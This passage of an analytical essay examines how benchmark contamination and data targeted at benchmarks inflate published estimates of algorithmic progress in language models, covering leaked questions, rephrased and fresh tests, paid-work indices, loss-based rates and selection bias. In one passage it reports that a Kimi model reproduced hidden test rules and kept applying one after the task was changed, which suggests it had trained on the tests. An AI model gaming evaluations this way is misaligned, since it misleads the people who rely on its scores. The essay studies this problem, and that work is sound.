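| MATH500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is much more direct evidence than a fall in scores. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, even reproduced a spelling mistake from one HumanEval problem. A zero in the table is weaker evidence, because a model may have trained on a question without reproducing it in this experiment.

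Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.3 and 1.5.

The adjustment is deliberately severe because it gives no credit for leaked questions, some of which a model might have solved anyway. On GSM8K, it reduces ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but more than 80% of the questions had leaked. The published percentages imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the remaining questions and 92% of the leaked ones. Either the model can solve most problems of this kind, or it had also trained on the remaining questions without reproducing them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new questions.

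Rewording a test exposes models that memorized its exact wording, but it may miss models that trained on paraphrases. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Such models have learned more than one exact sequence of words, so another rewording might not lower their scores much.

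### Changed coding tasks and hidden rules

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, tests whether coding agents can adapt to small changes in familiar tasks. It takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and alters their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. The reference solutions and tests change to match.

Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. But each model kept just over 80% of its original score, so most of its ability carried over. An extra requirement also gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. Measuring how much of the drop comes from this added difficulty would require a model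 that had no chance to train on similar tasks, which the comparison lacks.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, which grades agents with tests they cannot see, provides more specific evidence about the Kimi model. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

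Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output also referred to apparent hidden rules during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be mistaken. An earlier R40 Research report found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule even after the researchers edited the task to contradict it. This behaviour suggests exposure to the tests themselves, since greater difficulty cannot explain it.

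### Tests made from new material

Public tests become less reliable with age. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company was dropping a coding benchmark it had published 18 months earlier, because material from the benchmark had leaked into training data and it contained flawed tests.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the test every six months. The team's program, ArxivRoll, makes multiple-choice questions from newly posted research papers. A model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the passage that comes next. The team uses each set once, then retires it and publishes it so others can check the results.

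Liang and colleagues use these private tests to calculate two scores. The first compares a public benchmark with a private one in the same field. For a single pair, it is

2 × (P − F)/(P + F),

where P is the public score and F the score on the fresh private test. A model with 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. The full version averages such pairs and adds a similar term for benchmarks that have no match. The second score is the spread of a model's results across the private tests. Liang and colleagues treat the first as a measure of contamination and the second as a measure of "biased overtraining", meaning that a developer improved some fields at the expense of others.

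The two scores separate these causes less cleanly than their names suggest. A model with no contamination will also have a high first score if the private test is harder, or if the model has practised the public test's format, because putting sentences in order is a different task. The second score will be high for any model that is better in some fields than others, whatever the reason. Comparing models by rank reduces the effect of difficulty, since a harder test affects them all, but it does not distinguish leaked questions from legitimate practice.

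The tests seem fairly reliable. When the team generated questions from the same papers 32 times, Llama 3 8B's score had a standard deviation of less than one point. Rankings on the three types of question also agreed moderately well (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.76) with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses new questions to test consistency. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

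The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Occasional random mistakes could account for much of this fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 0.97^4, or about 89%, of the time. The fall therefore does not show that the single-try scores came from memorisation.

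The high single-try scores are evidence of general ability, since the questions were new and were selected to favour ones that earlier models had failed. The stricter measure is still useful for comparing models, because the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. Two models could pass the same threshold under a lenient rule and be far apart under a strict one. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about the mathematics and code in most mid-training mixtures.

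### Whether small models lose more

If the scores of models trained with little compute drop more than those of other models when the test changes, the records they set overstate the saving in compute. No published study appears to compare the drops by training compute. A few studies compare them by number of parameters, but this is a poor substitute because a small model may have trained on far more text than a large one.

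The results by model size are mixed. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested models on questions whose vocabulary or grammar had been changed without changing their meaning. When the vocabulary changed, larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score. On SQuAD and the medical benchmark AMEGA, they tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. The MMLU result may be partly because small models that start close to chance have few points to lose.

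*MGSM-Pro* (2026) changes the names and numbers in mathematics problems in several languages. In Google's Gemma family, the larger models' scores fell more, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family the larger model's score fell less. The researchers suggest that training recipes matter more than size. Gemini 3.0 Flash was also more robust than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. If newer models relied increasingly on familiar questions, it would be expected to be less robust.

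In *Brittlebench* (2026), leading commercial models lost about as many points as open-weight models when the researchers altered prompts from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The commercial models had higher scores on the original prompts, so greater capability did not make them less sensitive to the changes.

A small experiment in *Position* (2025), which argues for basing evaluations on a theory of capability, gives some support to the worry about small models. The experiment covered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. On the original version of one test, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family. Averaging over 20 reworded versions reversed both results. An analyst using the original test would have wrongly credited the smaller models with greater efficiency. But estimates from the original test were also noisier, so chance may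 have caused the original rankings.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions and only one did better, but that model rankings stayed largely the same across its benchmarks. A drop that most models share will not greatly distort a comparison of their compute.

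This evidence does not show that small models generally lose more, but models trained with less compute still might. Testing this would require older and newer models with known training compute, and two equally difficult versions of a benchmark, one public and one new. Researchers could then calculate how much compute the older and newer models need to reach the same score on each version, and check whether the reduction is smaller on the new one. The closest existing result is that the compute frontiers of the 56 models moved much closer together after the models were given equal preparation.

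### Private tests of paid work

Tasks that don't resemble exam questions are a stronger test of whether progress is general. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis, most of them previously completed by paid freelancers. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The team scores agents only on the 230 projects it keeps private.

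In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Practice with multiple-choice questions or short word problems could hardly produce such a rise. The projects require many kinds of files, and memorised answers don't help when the briefs are private. The projects are also much less like an exam than the held-out benchmarks in Apple's BETR experiments. Developers can train agents on similar commissioned work, which may explain part of the rise. But teaching a model to complete paid projects in many fields is much closer to improving its general capability than teaching it to answer multiple-choice questions.

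The size of the rise depends partly on how the index counts success. A project that is almost good enough counts as a failure, so agents can improve for some time before their success rate rises. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of agents, and these comparisons showed steady improvement while success rates were still close to zero.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence of real progress, but it cannot be converted into a compute multiplier or an annual rate of algorithmic progress because the index does not adjust for compute. The 2025 and 2026 agents may differ greatly in training compute, and a high effort setting also uses more compute while the agent works. Post-training and the software that lets the agent use tools also affect the scores. Calculating either measure would require the training compute of several models that reached the same success rate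 at different dates.

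## What the bias does to published rates of algorithmic progress

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2× to 60× a year. The lowest come from studies of how well models predict text, and the highest come from public benchmarks, where targeted data can raise scores the most. Targeted data could explain this pattern by inflating the benchmark-based rates, but the estimates also cover different years and stages of training.

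| Source | Measure of performance | Models from | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks on one scale | up to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement from several studies | up to early 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |
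| MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges mean different things. The range for *Algorithmic progress in language models* is a 95% confidence interval recalculated with newer data, and the range for Ho and colleagues mainly reflects differences between three generations of Llama. The last two are personal 80% ranges, and MIRI's is given around an overall judgement of 20× a year.

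### Rates measured by text prediction

Exam-like data has little influence on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers more than 200 models and measures how well each one predicts fixed collections of text. The study assumes that the loss is

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β,

where

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(m(Y − Y₀)).

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. A, B, α and β are constants. The rates n and m measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(n + m) a year. With the fitted values, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The original 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8.

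Practice with multiple-choice questions barely helps a model predict an encyclopedia article, and most of these models came out before developers adopted today's mid-training mixtures. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues more broadly that better training data of any kind only slightly improves the prediction of a fixed body of text.

Targeting can still affect the measurement because these text collections come with their own training sections. Researchers commonly trained early models on those sections, while later models learned from the web at large. Exposure to the style of the test therefore probably fell over the period, which would make the measured rate too low. The study also deliberately excludes post-training, so it misses much of what has improved since 2023.

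### Rates measured on many benchmarks

Targeted data can affect Ho and colleagues' estimate through b, their measure of recipe quality. Their central figure of 6× a year comes from the most capable models at each date. When they instead followed the models with the highest b, they got 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. A model whose training suits the benchmarks unusually well will have a high b, so choosing models this way favours those with the most effective targeted data. It also favours those with better architectures, and benchmark scores alone cannot separate the two effects.

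The choice of statistical method matters as much. According to Epoch AI, an ordinary regression on similar data gives 20× a year, while direct comparisons of models that reached the same capability give about 10× a year. Individual results from these comparisons range from 2× to 400×.

The capability scale seems to reflect more than practice with multiple-choice questions, because it also predicts time horizons well. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. However, capability and time horizons both rise with release date, so the correlation could be high even if the estimated rate of progress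 is somewhat too fast.

Targeted data could have a larger effect on MIRI's estimate. It comes from fitting a separate line for each five-point step on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median slope is 16× a year, and a weighted average of the slopes gives 57×, which the post rounds to 60×. The slopes for individual steps range from 2× to about 30,000×.

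The index gives heavy weight to recent benchmarks, including tests of agents that use software tools. Developers in 2023 could not prepare their models for benchmarks that did not yet exist, and almost none of them trained models to use tools, as the post acknowledges. The choice of benchmarks therefore almost guarantees that newer models have had more exposure to the test tasks. The post also uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, without counting the extra compute needed to produce the answers.

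As a check, the post compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a compute saving of about 40× a year. The base versions of the two models performed about equally well, so much of the saving was present before post-training. But the base versions include mid-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of targeted data from that of other improvements.

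### How far the rates could fall

The effect of the bias on an annual rate depends on how much of the gain is specific to the benchmarks. If a study measures a rate r, and a share s of the improvement (in log compute) appears only on benchmarks that developers targeted, the general rate is r^(1 − s).

| Measured rate | 10% specific | 25% specific | 50% specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7× | 2.3× | 1.7× |
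| 6× | 5.0× | 3.8× | 2.4× |
| 10× | 7.9× | 5.6× | 3.2× |
| 16× | 12× | 8.0× | 4.0× |
| 60× | 40× | 22× | 7.7× |

Correcting for this bias reduces high rates the most. If half of the improvement, on a log scale, is specific to the benchmarks, a range of 6× to 60× narrows to 2.4× to 7.7×.

No study has measured s for a broad index, but earlier experiments allow a rough guess. Apple's team cut the compute needed on ten benchmarks by a factor of 4.7 when it selected text for them, and by a factor of 3.0 when it selected text for 39 others. On a log scale, about 29% of the gain was specific to the targeted benchmarks. That gain came from data alone. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested a grid of recipes and text collections and found that data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain. Multiplying the two shares gives an s of about 19%, which would lower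 a measured rate of 10× to about 6.5×.

This guess is more likely to be too low than too high. Neither experiment included a final training stage with exam questions, and Apple's 39 other benchmarks resemble the ten. Equal preparation cut the recent gain on MMLU to a sixth, which would put s at about 83% for that benchmark. The share should be lower for an average over many benchmarks than for the lettered version of MMLU, which is one of the most heavily targeted tests. A share between a fifth and a half seems plausible for a general index, but the evidence does not exclude values outside that range.

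### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing two models at the same threshold avoids some of the statistical assumptions. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The two models used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU. Ho infers progress of 2× to 5× a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Over about 5.2 years, that compounds to a total saving of 37× to 4,300×.

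Targeted data could explain part of this. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU than older ones at equal compute, and almost all of that lead disappeared after equal preparation. If scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier invented example, 7.3 points correspond to a 4.1-fold increase in compute. Removing that factor lowers the annual range from 2×–5× to about 1.5×–3.8×. If preparation added twice as many points, the range would be about 1.2×–2.9×.

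Correcting for practice with the format would therefore lower the rate noticeably but would leave real progress in most of these cases. The remaining gain has several possible sources. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, which helps with the mathematics and science questions in MMLU. Its developers may also have used text or probabilities from a larger model, whose compute the comparison leaves out. Better-selected text can also teach a model more of the facts that MMLU tests, which is a real gain in knowledge even if the developer chose the text with MMLU in mind.

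### GPT-2 and nanochat

Byrnes discusses a small-scale comparison by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who trained a model called nanochat to match GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By his figures, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. His own run took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving roughly every nine months.

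This is a saving in money, and only part of it is a saving in FLOP. Byrnes suggests the following division, which he offers as a guess after a quick look:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Cheaper hardware and fuller use of the chips do not reduce the number of operations. The other two factors do, by a combined 40×, or 1.7× a year over seven years, which is well below most published rates. Without the data factor, the rate would be only 1.26× a year. On these figures, data accounts for more than half of the saving in FLOP, again measured in logarithms.

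Targeting accounts for only part of the 8×. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Educational pages suit knowledge questions, but they also contain real knowledge. If 29% of the gain from data is specific to the benchmarks, as in Apple's experiments, the general rate is about 1.55× a year instead of 1.7×. If the entire gain is specific, the rate is 1.26×. Even this extreme assumption lowers the annual rate by only about a quarter, because the gain accumulated over seven years.

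Byrnes's division is uncertain in other ways. One reader replied that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak capacity since 2019, so better use of the chips can account for less than a factor of 2. If so, some other factor must be larger than Byrnes guessed.

The same reader gave an example of a large gap between models that used neither distillation nor text written to resemble benchmarks. On HellaSwag, DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models matched two 2023 families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader found no obvious algorithmic reason for this in the published descriptions of the models. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books.

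If he is right, ordinary text can change the compute needed to reach the threshold by as much as targeted text does, and a large multiplier from data does not by itself indicate inflation. The example also concerns a single benchmark, where Apple's multipliers varied from 0.6 to 2.7 depending on the text selected. Books may suit a test about how everyday events continue. And because the older family was more efficient, a line through these three would show negative algorithmic progress.

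### Disagreement about the size of the correction

Ho concludes in Epoch AI's essay that the possibility that developers have optimised for benchmarks should make us only "slightly more skeptical" about fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent. He says he cannot be more precise. He notes that Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of software progress because of a similar concern in an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

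The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year supports Ho's view that gains generalise, but it does not show that they generalise fully, and even a modest shortfall compounds. An s of 25% would lower his central estimate from 10× a year to 5.6×. That is well inside his range of 2× to 50×, but over five years, total progress at the two rates would differ by a factor of about 18.

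Ho himself finds it hard to explain efficiency gains of 10× a year by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so gains at that rate imply a millionfold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. He thinks better data accounts for much of the gain, and that some improvements in architecture save more compute at larger scales.

Beren Millidge puts more weight on data. He points out that Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better, and he credits this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and closer to the tasks people measure. On this account, Llama 2 would probably still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts or the typical spam of a given year.

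The forum posts are an off-target task on which the multiplier may well be below one, but Millidge thinks it isn't a mistake to ignore such tasks. His claim that most algorithmic progress is data progress is therefore compatible with Ho's view that the bias is small. Millidge's claim is about where the gains come from, and Ho is asking whether they extend to valuable tasks that benchmarks miss. If targeted text improves performance on most work that people want done, the published rates can be roughly right even if most of the progress comes from data.

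Byrnes agrees that data matters but doubts that the core algorithms have improved quickly. He guesses that they have become less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the correction of an early error in how developers balanced model size against data. He contrasts this with a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Some readers thought Amodei's figure included gains from better data, which would remove much of the conflict.

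The discussion beneath MIRI's post came closest to an argument about the size of the bias. One commenter said the post's estimate was too high, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have optimised for benchmarks, and partly because reasoning models use more compute to answer. The commenter thought contamination was probably a minor factor. The post's author accepted benchmark optimisation and contamination as important limitations, but questioned whether reasoning training was one, since the adoption of the Transformer also counts as algorithmic progress. Both still thought 3× a year was much too low.

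They also made similar forecasts. For the year to September 2026, the author predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to score 65 on the index, and the commenter predicted a fall of about 13-fold. But the commenter expected the index to exaggerate the underlying progress. More data from the same benchmark cannot settle their disagreement about how much of the progress is general.

The commenter had also suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the commenter withdrew the point.

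### Selection bias

Targeted data is one of several possible sources of error, and others may be as large. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) examines what happens when developers decide how much to train after they have seen how good their methods are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats the quality of methods as depending only on the date, but some developers have better methods than others in the same year, and this may influence how much data and compute they use.

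To keep the mathematics simple, Whitfill considers only the amount of training data D. The true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε,

where ε is the part of a developer's quality that the date does not explain, and the annual rate of progress is β_year/β. An analyst who cannot observe ε leaves it out. If developers with better methods use less data, the analyst sees small runs with low loss and concludes that extra data does little. The estimate of β is then too low and the rate of progress too high. If developers with better methods use more data, the error goes the other way.

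Quality and the amount of data could plausibly be correlated positively or negatively. A company with strong engineering may be good at both methods and data collection, while a company with a lead in methods may not need a larger run to release the best model. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between quality and the amount of data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

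One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* found about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means that the study overstates the logarithm of the annual growth factor about ninefold, so 2.8× a year would become about 1.12×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, and the original paper attributes the discrepancy to the scale of its models. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho, the paper's first author, describes the criticism as potentially devastating. Whitfill and two colleagues later estimated progress at about 3× a year, close to the published rate, with a range of 2× to 40×.

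Targeted data could make this problem worse. A developer with an effective mid-training mixture may reach its target scores with a small model and see no reason to train a larger one. The analyst would then observe high scores at low compute, and attribute too little of the improvement to compute and too much to time.

### Dependence on scale

Another source of error is the assumption that an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023. In their small experiments, the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9×. Adding other studies' rough estimates of the gains from data, tokenisation and networks that use only some of their parameters raised the total to about 76×, or 1.5× a year.

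They then extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by their trend line. At that scale, the total gain was 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352×, a better balance between model size and data 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. The first two, which both depend on scale, made up 88% of the gain on a log scale.

The same history therefore gives a rate of 1.5× or 2.1× a year, depending on the size of the model. The choice of baseline can matter even more. A series of ever larger Transformers with a modern design appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but it shows no progress against ordinary Transformers, over which its advantage stays at 2×. The apparent growth comes from larger training runs, which increase the benefit of the original switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

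These results leave a gap of 6.5× between the experiments and the earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection might explain some of it, but they ran no experiments with different datasets. If better data explained the whole gap, it would have contributed about 19% a year. They also cite a large comparison of web collections in which most older collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while the developers of DCLM-Baseline claimed a gain of 10×. The extrapolation is shaky because it extends results from models with fewer than 30 million parameters across several orders of magnitude of compute. An earlier version, which Epoch AI's essay cites, gave 2.23× a year and a total above 20,000×.

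Differences in scale may bias estimates in the opposite direction, because training on targeted data seems to help weak models most. Correcting for only one of these effects may make an estimate worse.

### Evidence from loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released measurements that training on exam questions can hardly have inflated. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented the pretraining record of OpenAI's models and proposed perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, as a common measure for developers. The test text was a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own software that the company had kept out of training.

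*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to log-perplexity results. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, but the fit excludes one internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

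Learning to choose between lettered options would not improve results on this test much, so the faster fall is good evidence that pretraining improved in a way that benchmark practice does not explain. It is weaker evidence about pretraining in general, because the test contains only code. Training mixtures with more code, or more code like OpenAI's own, would lower this loss more than the loss on novels or medical papers. Targeted data can therefore affect a measure of loss too, if the mixture becomes more like the text on which the developer measures loss.

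The record also plots loss against release date, not compute, so it does not give a rate of algorithmic progress. A larger training run and a better recipe would both make loss fall faster. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not require research to have suddenly sped up. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. gw treats this as the baseline that other explanations must improve on, not as an established fact.

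Loss also misses improvements made after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic, in which loss also falls over time, and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

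On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. With their central value of k, the difference of 0.74 corresponds to about 80 times the training compute, yet an analyst looking only at pretraining loss would see no progress between the two models. Part of the 80× may reflect training aimed at the mathematics and code common in benchmarks, but o3 can also solve problems that GPT-4o cannot. Loss-based rates therefore probably understate progress in finished models, while benchmark-based rates probably overstate it.

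### What an estimate would have to report

To put limits on the bias, a study needs two rates for the same models. Suppose that over t years the compute to threshold falls by a factor of M_public on public benchmarks and by M_new on tasks that the developers could not have targeted. The general rate is M_new^(1/t), and targeted data inflates the annual rate by a factor of

(M_public / M_new)^(1/t).

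If the training compute needed to reach a given score falls 100× over two years on public benchmarks but only 49× on new tasks, the published rate of progress would be 10× a year and the general rate 7×. The bias would then inflate the annual rate by a factor of about 1.4. For the new tasks to measure the general rate, they have to be different in kind from the public benchmarks as well as newer.

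Preparing all models equally for the test can provide a second limit. The rate measured before this preparation includes the whole benefit of earlier practice. The rate measured afterwards excludes that benefit, along with any real skills the preparation taught. If the preparation was thorough, and other tasks improved no faster than the tested ones, the general rate should lie between the two. This range may be wide, but readers would know its size.

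Both calculations depend on the slope of scores against compute, so a study should report the slope, its uncertainty and the rate at several thresholds. A rate that changes from 3× to 30× when the threshold moves by ten points is a poor measure of progress in general. The study should also report how it counted compute for teacher models, synthetic text, post-training and long answers.

Only developers know how much exam-like text each model received, at what stage of training, and which benchmarks guided the choice of data mixture. With this information, outsiders could check whether the models that set low-compute records also had the most targeted data.

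None of this removes selection bias, because developers would still have chosen how much compute to use. Whitfill suggests either finding an outside influence that changed how much compute developers used but not the quality of their methods, or running an experiment in which researchers assign compute or methods at random. A developer could train models with an old and a new recipe, each with and without targeted data, at several scales and with the same post-training. It could then publish the compute multipliers on both targeted and untargeted tasks.
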